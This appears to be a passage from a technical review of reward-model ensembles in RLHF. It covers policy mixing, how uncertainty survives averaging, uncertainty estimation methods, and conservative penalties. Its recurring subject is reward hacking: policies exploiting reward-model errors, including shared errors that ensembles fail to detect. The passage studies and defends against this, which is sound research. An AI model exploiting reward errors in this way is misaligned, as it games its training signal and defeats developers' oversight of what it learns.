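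Hamidieh and colleagues also found that the policies are more alike in behavior than in weights. The 20 GRPO policies' weight updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet their changes in log-probability varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards did. A mixture of the policies can therefore sometimes approximate the result of training on a new reward that is not a weighted sum of the originals. To find the mixing weights, they use the new reward to score several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then fit those scores to the policies' log-probability changes.

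In the most practical test, they used a mixture of policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The mixture matched the full gain in reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. A mixture of nine policies trained on other developers' reward models recovered only 60% of the gain, compared with 70% for best-of-16 with the large reward model.

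Checking how well the fit predicts held-out scores can reveal an unreliable mixture before anyone uses it. Across 50 tests with rewards left out of the original set, 3 of 23 predictions with a good fit failed on both reward and divergence, compared with 15 of 27 with a poor fit. However, the threshold for a good fit did not carry over between groups of policies. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether mixtures predict rare failures or other side effects of training, which matter most if the reward model has exploitable errors.

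### Mixing policies during training

The mixtures so far combine policies that have already been trained. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) presents PRISM, which combines policies throughout training. PRISM learns one policy per reward and a shared "negative" policy, which favours responses that score badly on any of the rewards. At each token, it adds the positive policies' logits with weights α_k and subtracts the negative policy's logits with weight γ, where Σ α_k − γ = 1. All the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, and the combined policy generates the responses used for training.

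Liang and colleagues argue that a single combined reward makes conflicting goals compete in every update. But by the geometric identity, mixing policies and mixing rewards have the same optimum when there is no negative policy. Any advantage of mixing policies must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum, or from the extra penalty for failing on one reward.

They compared PRISM with GRPO on the sum or product of the rewards, and with GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding. On two sets of science questions, PRISM had the highest overall score with all three language models. Its lead was 17.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mostly because more of its answers followed the required format. On the harder set, 81% of PRISM's answers followed the format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while accuracy was 33% against 31%. With a 3-billion-parameter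 Qwen model, PRISM's overall lead was only 0.6 points.

PRISM's reported lead of 8.0 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is too large. For the other methods, the score on the harder set is the mean of format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. PRISM's published score is 58.5, but the mean of its three figures is 47.6. Using 47.6 cuts the lead to 2.6 points.

On a tool-use benchmark, PRISM scored 53.5% and GDPO 52.1%. Removing the negative policy lowered PRISM's score to 52.8%, and letting each policy write its own training responses lowered it to 52.5%. The second result suggests that training the policies on text the mixture produces helps somewhat, but the differences are small. None of the baselines mixed separately trained policies, so the experiments don't compare PRISM with MOD.

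A related method, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), averages the weights of policies trained on a single reward model, and does so at three stages. During training, the KL penalty pulls each policy towards a moving average of its own weights instead of a fixed reference. *WARP* then merges several independently trained policies by interpolating along an arc, because a plain average of their nearly perpendicular updates would be shorter than the updates themselves. Finally, it moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model, and can repeat the procedure from there.

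The last stage has an exact counterpart for probabilities. A geometric mixture with weight η on the trained policy and 1 − η on the reference is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/η, so moving halfway back to the reference doubles the penalty. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, WARP gave higher rewards than ordinary training at the same KL divergence, but it required several reinforcement learning runs per round. The policies it averages differ only in their training runs, so averaging can reduce the randomness of reinforcement learning, but they all share any error in the single reward model.

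## Which averages keep information about uncertainty

In the worked example, three reward models give A margins over B of 5, −2 and −2, for a mean of 0.33. Three models that each gave a margin of 0.33 would have the same mean, but they would all score A and B as close, whereas the models in the example give large margins in opposite directions. The difference matters because more training data might settle a disagreement between models but won't make a close choice less close. Whether developers can still tell the two cases apart depends on what they averaged.

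### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the probability that a rater prefers A, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.69 nats, at p = 50%. For M members with probabilities p_i and mean probability p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_i) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄).

This follows because each KL divergence is the expected value of log p_i − log p̄ under p_i. The first term gives −H(p_i). Averaging the second term over the members replaces the expectation under p_i with one under p̄, which gives H(p̄).

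The last term is the mutual information between the choice and the member. It measures how much a choice made by a randomly picked member reveals, on average, about which member made it. Because entropy is concave, the term is a Jensen gap, so it is never negative and is zero only if every member gives the same probability.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights. They interpret the mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the version for a finite ensemble. Applied to three sets of margins, it gives:

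| Margins | Mean margin | Mean probability of A | Total entropy | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −2, −2 | 0.33 | 41% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 58% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| −0.36, −0.36, −0.36 | −0.36 | 41% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same mean margin, and the first and third have the same mean probability. Total entropy is nearly equal for all three. Only splitting the total entropy into its components shows that the models in the first ensemble disagree.

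Depeweg and colleagues also use variance to split uncertainty. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as 0, the total variance p̄(1 − p̄) equals the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) plus the variance of the p_i. In the example, 0.24 = 0.07 + 0.17. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) uses the variance of the p_i, the members' preference probabilities, to choose which pairs of summaries to send to raters.

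Mutual information suits the same purpose, since it equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's weights from one more label. Selecting by total entropy would also pick pairs on which raters are split, where another label would do little to reduce that uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues compared the two rules on three small regression problems, and mutual information led to better predictions on two and about equal ones on the third.

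### What remains after each kind of averaging

A weight-averaged reward model outputs one score per response. A near-zero difference between two responses' scores still indicates a close choice, but it doesn't show whether the members agreed. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of WARM. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) write that weight averaging "trades the distributional signal for robustness". Developers can still measure disagreement if they keep the members' original weights. They could train a policy against the merged model and occasionally score a sample of the policy's responses with the separate members to check whether disagreement is growing.

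With reward averaging, every member has already scored the response, so keeping the spread only requires storing M numbers. Developers need to record which member gave which score, because the mean and standard deviation for each response don't show whether the members agree on which response is better. Suppose three models score A at 10, 0 and −10. If they score B at 9, −1 and −11, every model prefers A by exactly 1. If they score B at −11, −1 and 9, the margins are 21, 1 and −19. B has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 8.2 in both cases.

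Averaging probabilities preserves the total entropy but not the split between each member's own uncertainty and disagreement among members. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the two extremes, which have the same mean probabilities. In one, every member gives all outcomes equal probability. In the other, every member is certain, but equal numbers favour each outcome.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains that how to count disagreement among the models depends on what developers plan to deploy. If they will pick one of the candidate models, not knowing which is best adds a separate term to their expected loss. If they deploy the averaged probabilities as a single model, the same amount becomes part of that model's entropy. In the example, a reward model trained to imitate the average would give A a probability of 41%, and all 0.68 nats of its entropy would look like inconsistency among raters.

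An arithmetic mixture of policies turns disagreement into varied responses, but the policies' own randomness also produces variety. If the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often, the entropy split applies to the policies as well:

| β | Entropy of the mixture | Mean entropy of the policies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
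| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Varied responses reliably indicate disagreement only when the KL penalty is weak. When it is stronger, developers can check for disagreement by recording which policy wrote each response and comparing the policies' outputs.

The geometric mixture produces A 58% of the time at β = 1, exactly as it would if all three models had given a margin of 0.33. Its normaliser S differs between the two cases, because −log S is 0.88 nats when the models disagree and zero when they are identical. A system that mixes policies token by token computes a similar sum at every step, so with almost no extra computation it could log where in a response the policies diverge, though not which policy dissents. A policy trained directly on the mean reward provides no such number, even though training would ideally produce the same policy as the geometric mixture.

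### When disagreement is epistemic uncertainty

Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty only if the members estimate the same thing. If the three models represent three people, the 0.42 nats come from a real difference of opinion, which more comparisons would not remove. All 0.68 nats are then aleatoric for anyone predicting the choice of a person drawn at random from the three.

The interpretation can also fail for copies trained on the same data. The mean entropy of the members is a good estimate of the raters' inconsistency only if the members are roughly right, and Wimmer and colleagues point out that it can be higher or lower than the true value. They also object that mutual information can be low when it should be high. If the members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only 0.19 nats, compared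 with 0.69 if half the members are certain of A and half are certain of B.

A more basic objection is that the spread may come from the training method. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses models whose data determine the weights in some directions and leave them at their random starting values in others. There, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting values, so doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty with no change in the data. If the training objective instead determines every weight, the spread disappears, however little data there was. This is a particular concern for ensembles of small reward heads on one frozen network, where the starting weights are often the only difference between members.

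### Getting a spread from one network

Several methods produce a spread of scores without running M full reward models. *RewardUQ* puts several small neural networks on top of a frozen language model as reward heads and takes the standard deviation of their scores. To keep the heads different, it penalises each for moving away from its random starting weights. All the heads receive the same features from the language model, so they can differ in how they use a feature but not in which features they receive.

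Monte Carlo dropout creates ensemble members from a single trained network by scoring the response several times at inference, each time with different random units switched off. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, using the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. Dropout is applied just before the last layer, so the rest of the network runs only once per response.

For a linear head, the variance of the dropout scores has a simple form. If unit j contributes c_j to the reward and dropout switches off a fraction q of the units, scaling up the rest to compensate, the variance is

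q/(1 − q) · Σ c_j².

With a dropout rate of q = 10%, a reward of 2 from a single unit has a standard deviation of 0.67. If 100 units contribute equally to the same reward, the standard deviation is 0.067. Dropout therefore gives a larger spread when a score depends on fewer units, which isn't the same as the model having been trained on fewer relevant comparisons. The spread also depends on the dropout rate the developers chose.

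### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is more closely tied to the data. It centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and derives the spread from how sharply the loss rises around them. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, weights far from the trained ones in that direction fit the data poorly, so the uncertainty there is small.

For a linear head on features z, the formulas in *RewardUQ* are

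H = Σ σ′(Δ) · (z_c − z_r)(z_c − z_r)ᵀ + λI

and a standard deviation of √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) for the reward. The sum runs over the training comparisons, z_c and z_r are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and H here is a matrix of second derivatives, not an entropy. The term λI comes from a prior that favours small weights.

Suppose λ = 1, and the two responses in each of 100 close comparisons differ by 1 in one feature and in no other. Each comparison adds about 0.25 to that feature's diagonal entry in H, which comes to about 26 once λ is included. For a response with a value of 1 on the feature, the feature contributes a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the two responses had never differed on the feature in any comparison, it would contribute a standard deviation of 1.

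Features that depend only on the prompt have the same value for both responses in a comparison, so their weights keep all of their prior uncertainty. This uncertainty corresponds to the arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt. Using z_A − z_B instead of z cancels it and gives the uncertainty of the margin between the two responses.

In its experiments, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor σ′(Δ) so that it can update H with little computation as new comparisons arrive. But σ′(Δ) is at most 0.25, so where the data dominate the prior, leaving it out at least halves the standard deviation, which falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in the example. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant can only partly correct this, because σ′(Δ) differs between comparisons.

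*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also estimates uncertainty from the last layer's features. It argues for using this layer because its weights come entirely from the preference data, while the rest of the network learned general features in pretraining.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, instead apply the approximation to LoRA adapters throughout the network. They treat the reward as linear in the adapter weights near the trained values, so its variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights and Σ is their covariance matrix. They tested this on a reward model with 70 million parameters, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The method takes more memory and computation than applying the approximation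 to a linear head. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it needs a lot of memory to represent the curvature of the loss and has to compute gradients every time it scores an input.

Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble, but their formula for the ensemble's variance uses only the variance each member predicts for its own output. It should also include the spread between members. If the three models in the worked example each predicted a variance of 0.09 for their margins, the formula would give the mean margin a standard deviation of 0.17, even though the margins range from −2 to 5.

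### Models that predict a mean and a variance

A reward model can also output a variance directly, by treating each response's reward as normally distributed and predicting the mean and variance. A standard Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that the sigmoid accounts for all of the raters' inconsistency. Training fits the predicted variance to noise in the labels, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty and won't necessarily rise for an unfamiliar response.

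A single comparison can't separate this variance from the margin. By the earlier approximation, a mean margin of 2 with a variance of 8 gives a preference probability of 73%, and so does a margin of 0.98 with no variance. The network has to learn to distinguish these cases from comparisons of each response with many others, or from direct ratings.

To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) trains an ensemble of models that predict distributions. Its measures include the largest difference between any two members' scores and the largest variance any member predicts. It uses the variance to cover both kinds of uncertainty.

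*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward instead of a variance, so the distribution can be lopsided. The median is the score, and the width of an interval around it is the uncertainty. Held-out ratings determine how wide the interval must be to contain, say, 90% of true rewards. That coverage is guaranteed on average for responses like the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses, so the guarantee may not hold when developers most need it.

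### Keeping a spread alongside averaged weights

Two other methods combine weight averaging with some record of disagreement. *RewardUQ* includes neither in its survey of methods, though it lists reward-model studies that use heads, LoRA adapters, dropout, the Laplace approximation and predicted variances.

One is to fit a normal distribution to the members' weights, centred on their average. Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, SWAG, in 2019, using weights from different points in one training run. Developers can sample new networks from the distribution or estimate the spread from the merged network's gradient. In the earlier Taylor expansion, member i's reward differs from the merged reward by about ∇r · d_i, where d_i is the distance of its weights from the average. These differences cancel in the mean, but their squares don't, so

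variance of the members' rewards ≈ (1/M) Σ (∇r · d_i)².

This has the same form as the Laplace variance gᵀΣg, but the covariance matrix comes from the ensemble members instead of the curvature of the loss.

In the two-layer version of the worked example, the true standard deviation of the margins is 3.3. The gradient estimate is 2.2, because the members are too far apart for a linear approximation to be accurate. Storing only a separate variance for each weight lowers the estimate to 1.6, because these variances don't record that the rare feature's detector and readout weight are always present or absent together.

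The other method is to average weights within groups of reward models and keep the averaged models as an ensemble. A natural grouping is by pretrained model, since weight averaging requires shared pretraining. A developer with five reward models from each of two pretrained models would then run two averaged networks instead of the ten original ones.

Merging models within groups keeps the disagreement between groups but discards the disagreement within them, so the grouping matters. In the two-layer example, merging the two models that both give a margin of −2 leaves the mutual information at 0.42 nats if the merged model counts double. Merging the model that gives 5 with one that gives −2 produces a margin of −0.25. Both remaining models then favour B, and if they count equally, the mutual information falls to 0.07 nats.

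### Comparing the costs

Small ensembles give poor estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The error for K members is √(2/(K − 1)), so reducing it to 20% takes 51 members. A Laplace approximation has no sampling error, though its formula may be wrong in other ways. On a linear head with d features, it adds about d² multiplications, or 17 million for 4,096 features, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 7 billion per token.

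In the table, a pass is one run of a full network over a response, M is the number of members, and K is the number of random samples.

| Method | Cost per response | Information kept | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | One pass | One score, no spread | Shared pretraining |
| Reward averaging | M passes | Mean score, plus the full split if developers store every score | Comparable scales |
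| Probability averaging | M passes | Total entropy | Margins that are accurate log-odds |
| Arithmetic mixture of policies | One pass, by a randomly picked policy | Disagreement mixed with each policy's own randomness | M trained policies |
| Geometric mixture of policies | M passes | Overall disagreement, in the normaliser | M trained policies with one vocabulary |
| Several heads | One pass | Spread between heads | Heads that stay different |
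| LoRA adapters | M passes, but memory for about one network | Spread between adapters | One pretrained model |
| Dropout at inference | K passes, or one if only the last layer varies | Sensitivity to missing units | A suitable dropout rate |
| Laplace, linear head | One pass and a small matrix product | Lack of relevant training data, given fixed features | Second derivatives of the training loss |
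| Laplace, LoRA adapters | One pass and a gradient | The same, with adaptable features | Much more memory |
| Predicted variance or quantiles | One pass | Mainly noise in the labels | Ratings, or many comparisons per response |
| Normal distribution around averaged weights | K passes, or one and a gradient | Approximate spread of the members | Members with similar weights |
| Weight averages in G groups | G passes | Disagreement between groups | Shared pretraining within each group |

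## Using disagreement to penalise rewards, and what it misses

When one reward model scores a response far above the others, it may have made an error that optimisation would exploit. Averaging only reduces the error. If one of five models overestimates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2. Conservative rules lower a response's reward when the models disagree about it.

### The conservative rules

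Let r̄ be the members' mean score for a response and s their standard deviation. Developers can replace the mean with:

- the minimum score, min r_i
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λs²
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, r̄ − ks (the lower confidence bound).

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, call the minimum worst-case optimisation and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

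The minimum needs no tuning, but it falls further below the mean as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the average gap is 0.85 standard deviations with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The variance penalty is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles s but quadruples s², so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may be far too large or too small for another.

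The penalties also respond differently to a single faulty member. Suppose four of five members agree and the fifth scores a response h points higher. The mean rises by 0.2h, the standard deviation is 0.4h and the variance is 0.16h². With k = 1, the standard deviation penalty lowers the reward by 0.2h overall, so a policy can't gain by exploiting one member. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty changes the reward by 0.2h − 0.08h² overall, so any overestimate below 2.5 points still raises it. With λ = 0.1, any overestimate below 12.5 points does.

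In the worked example, three reward models prefer A to B by 5, −2 and −2. If B scores zero in every model, the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.33 − 3.30 = −2.97 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. The minimum, −2, also favours B. But these results depend on giving B the same score in every model, which makes B look certain. Each model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so one could equally give A a score of zero, or put the zero halfway between the two responses:

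| Zero point | Mean minus standard deviation: A, B | Minimum: A, B | Winner under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score | −2.97, 0 | −2, 0 | B |
| Halfway | −1.48, −1.82 | −1, −2.5 | A |
| A's score | 0, −3.63 | 0, −5 | A |

With the zero halfway between the two responses, both have the same standard deviation, so the penalty can't change which one wins. A sensible zero point is the score of an ordinary response from the reference policy. Training then favours a new response only if the members largely agree that it is better than what the policy already does.

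Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from one expression,

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the members and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. Expanding it gives r̄ − s²/(2β) plus further terms, so the variance penalty is the expansion cut short, with λ = 1/(2β).

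The same expression describes a game in which an adversary reweights the members to lower a response's reward, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. In the example at β = 1, with B at zero, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the two models that give A −2. The KL penalty is log(3/2), or 0.41, and adding it to −2 gives A an effective reward of −1.59. The full expression can never go below the lowest member's score, but the variance penalty with the matching λ of 0.5 does, giving A −5.11.

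### The case for conservative rules

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data.

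With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, all the ensemble rules beat the average single model. The gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero lies on the gold model's scale, so the change in gold score as n grew is better evidence. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were selected by the minimum or with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5. With clean labels, even the mean showed no overoptimisation. Much of the benefit therefore came from having five models, and the conservative rules mattered most when the labels were noisy.

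Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. After 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty had reduced it but not eliminated it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these methods prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance. The gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

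Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean exploits individual members' errors. But it is weak evidence, because the penalty would keep the variance low whether or not it improved the policy's responses.

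### Why other experiments found no advantage

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the lower confidence bound performed similarly, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually as good as the conservative rules or better. The designs of the first two studies differ in several ways:

| | Coste and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | Three |
| Size of reward models | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
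| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 | 200 |
| Preference data | Gold model's labels, with up to 25% flipped | A noisy dataset and a human-labelled one |
| Penalty | Variance, or the minimum | Standard deviation |
| Measure of quality | Gold score | Win rate according to GPT-4 |

Search strength is a plausible explanation. Choosing among 200 responses moves the distribution by at most 4.3 nats, compared with 8.4 for 12,500, so rare responses with extreme errors are less likely to appear. Larger reward models probably also make fewer such errors. A penalty based on three members is also very noisy, because by the formula in the previous section, a variance estimated from three normally distributed scores has a relative error of 100%.

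The experiments of Coste and colleagues give direct evidence for only one of these factors, label noise. In best-of-n, the mean overoptimised only when they flipped labels. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging rewards preserves more memorised wrong labels than averaging weights does. If different members memorise different wrong labels, they will disagree about the responses those labels affect, and a penalty can detect this. But Zhang and colleagues also trained on a noisy dataset, so label noise can't be the whole explanation.

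### Penalising the policy instead of the reward

A conservative rule lowers the reward of a response on which the members disagree. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, instead make it more expensive to change how often the policy produces that response. They multiply the usual penalty by the members' variance σ², so the policy maximises the average of

r̄(x, y) − β·σ²(x, y)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

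For a simplified version with a quadratic limit on how far the policy can move, they prove that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to be worse than the reference policy. The ordinary policy moves in proportion to the estimated rewards, while the variance-aware one first divides each reward by its variance, so uncertain rewards count for less. In an example with three responses, dividing by the variance cut the chance of doing worse than the reference from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that errors average zero and are independent across responses, so it doesn't cover systematic errors such as overrating every long answer.

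For the variance-weighted KL penalty, they give the optimal policy as π_ref·exp(r̄/(βσ²)), renormalised. This is exact only if every response to a prompt has the same variance. In general, the requirement that the probabilities sum to one puts another term inside the exponential:

π* = π_ref · exp((r̄ − μ)/(βσ²) − 1),

where μ is a constant for each prompt. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, both have a reward of zero, and their variances are 1 and 4. The published formula leaves them at 50% each, but at β = 1 the true optimum produces the lower-variance response 74% of the time. The weighted penalty therefore favours responses on which the members agree, even if those responses are no better. The extra term also makes the optimum independent of each prompt's arbitrary constant, whereas adding a constant to both rewards changes the published formula's answer.

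In their first experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan put ten linear reward heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter network and trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with each method. A larger reward model scored the reference policy at 0.19 on average, the variance-aware policies at 0.22 and the ordinary policies at 0.34. The variance was 0.012 for the variance-aware policies and 0.06 for the ordinary ones. The variance-aware method should make a policy less likely to score below the reference, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply a 39% chance of that for a variance-aware policy and 27% for an ordinary one.

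The July 2025 version of the work, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, reports better results with 80 variance-aware policies and 80 ordinary ones. The variance-aware policies scored 0.34 on average and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5% of the variance-aware policies scored below the reference, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

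The variance-aware method lowered this risk in all six further comparisons, which used Mistral and Qwen policies, from 36% to 7% in one and from 48% to 41% in another. In these tests, a language model gave each response an interval of plausible scores. Training used a random score from the interval, and evaluation used its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero, so the tests couldn't show what happens when every reward is biased in the same direction.

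*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) shrinks a reward towards zero when the reward models in the ensemble disagree or when human annotators disagree widely. This lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones, so it can increase the reward for a bad response, whereas subtracting a penalty would decrease it. Including annotator disagreement also makes training cautious about subjects on which people simply hold different views.

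### Pessimism without a reward model

DPO can also overoptimise, although it trains no separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to an ensemble of DPO policies. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, after a correction for each prompt. This amounts to optimising the minimum of the members' implicit rewards, which follows from the closed form for the optimal policy.

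To correct for the arbitrary constants, the method subtracts, for each member, the average implicit reward over responses to the same prompt in the other members' data. In the worked example at β = 1, the members' lowest probabilities are 11.9% for A and 0.7% for B, so without the correction the combined policy would produce A 95% of the time. With reward models that score B at zero, the minimum rule chooses B instead.

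To sample from the combined policy, again leaving the correction aside, PEPO draws a response from one member. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability given by the member that produced it. In the example, PEPO would accept 12.6% of draws, so it would need about eight on average. Because disagreement makes rejection more common, Barla and colleagues suggest a system could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections. They also use a faster approximation that applies the rule token by token.

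For finite sets of prompts and responses, PEPO provably competes with any policy whose typical responses the data cover well. The known guarantees for plain DPO require the data to cover the responses of every possible policy. But the proof for PEPO requires impractically many ensemble members. Even with one prompt and ten possible responses, it needs 27 members for 95% confidence.

Two or three members were enough in the experiments. With 7-billion-parameter models, adding too many made the results worse, because each member had less data. The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for a few epochs and then fell considerably, while PEPO's rose and stabilised. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO's best win rate against the starting model was 76.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 87.2% for a Mistral model with 7 billion. The better of two other methods for preventing overoptimisation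 reached 70.7% and 82.8%. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the minimum rule, since none of the baselines averages the same members.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies that train first on fixed data, with a penalty that keeps them close to the reference, and then online against an ensemble of three reward models. It finds that a stronger penalty in the first stage can lead to more reward hacking in the second, when the policy exploits responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

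### Testing whether disagreement predicts error

All these methods assume that disagreement is a sign of error. An early test of that assumption, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave discouraging results. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model, giving each member a different starting reward head and a different random half of the comparisons. The models predicted which of two summaries people preferred.

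They first used disagreement to choose which comparison to label from each random set of 16. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. Two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice.

To find out why, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and used its probabilities to generate labels. This gave them the true preference probability for every pair, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at best about 13% of the variance in error. The ensembles' average probabilities were still well calibrated, which shows that good calibration doesn't imply that disagreement is informative.

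A correlation of 0.36 is not quite as bad as it looks, because even a perfect estimate of each error's variance would not predict the errors perfectly. A score with a large error variance can still happen to be accurate. But the estimates also failed to improve data selection, which suggests they were poor. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and proposed pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this and got better ensembles, although the members still shared some errors.

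In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small reward heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout in a DPO policy, and the Laplace approximation for a linear head. It trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them all on RewardBench.

The test puts an interval around each response's reward and counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A method scores well if many of its correct predictions are confident and few of its wrong ones are. Because the intervals surround the individual rewards rather than the difference between them, they can overlap even when every member gives the same response the higher reward. The experiments reduce this problem by centring the rewards near zero.

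The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which also adapt the rest of the network. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated uncertainty estimates that need little compute. *RewardUQ* did not use any of the estimates in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether a better score on this test means less reward hacking.

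### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical reason why disagreement can mislead. They write each of J members' scores as the true quality plus an error, leaving aside constants for each prompt. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in the mean score has variance

σ²·(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The expected disagreement, meaning the variance of the members' scores around their mean, is

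σ²·(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two always add up to σ². Averaging cancels exactly the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, and the mean keeps the rest. For five members and σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the reward models' errors become more correlated, the mean reward becomes less reliable and the models disagree less. An ensemble whose members nearly always agree may therefore be more dangerous to optimise against than one whose members often disagree.

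At a correlation of 0.5, half of each member's error variance is common to all five members, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The other half is specific to each member, and averaging cuts it to 0.1, so the mean has an error variance of 0.6. A developer who assumed independent errors would estimate only the 0.1, and would put the mean's standard error at 0.32 instead of the true 0.77.

The model also suggests why penalties so often fail to help. If the members' errors are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations for every response, the amount they disagree about a response is statistically independent of the error in its mean score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation then only adds noise to the ranking. A penalty can help if some responses have larger errors than others and the members disagree more about those responses. It can also help if individual members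 occasionally make very large errors, as small reward models trained on flipped labels might.

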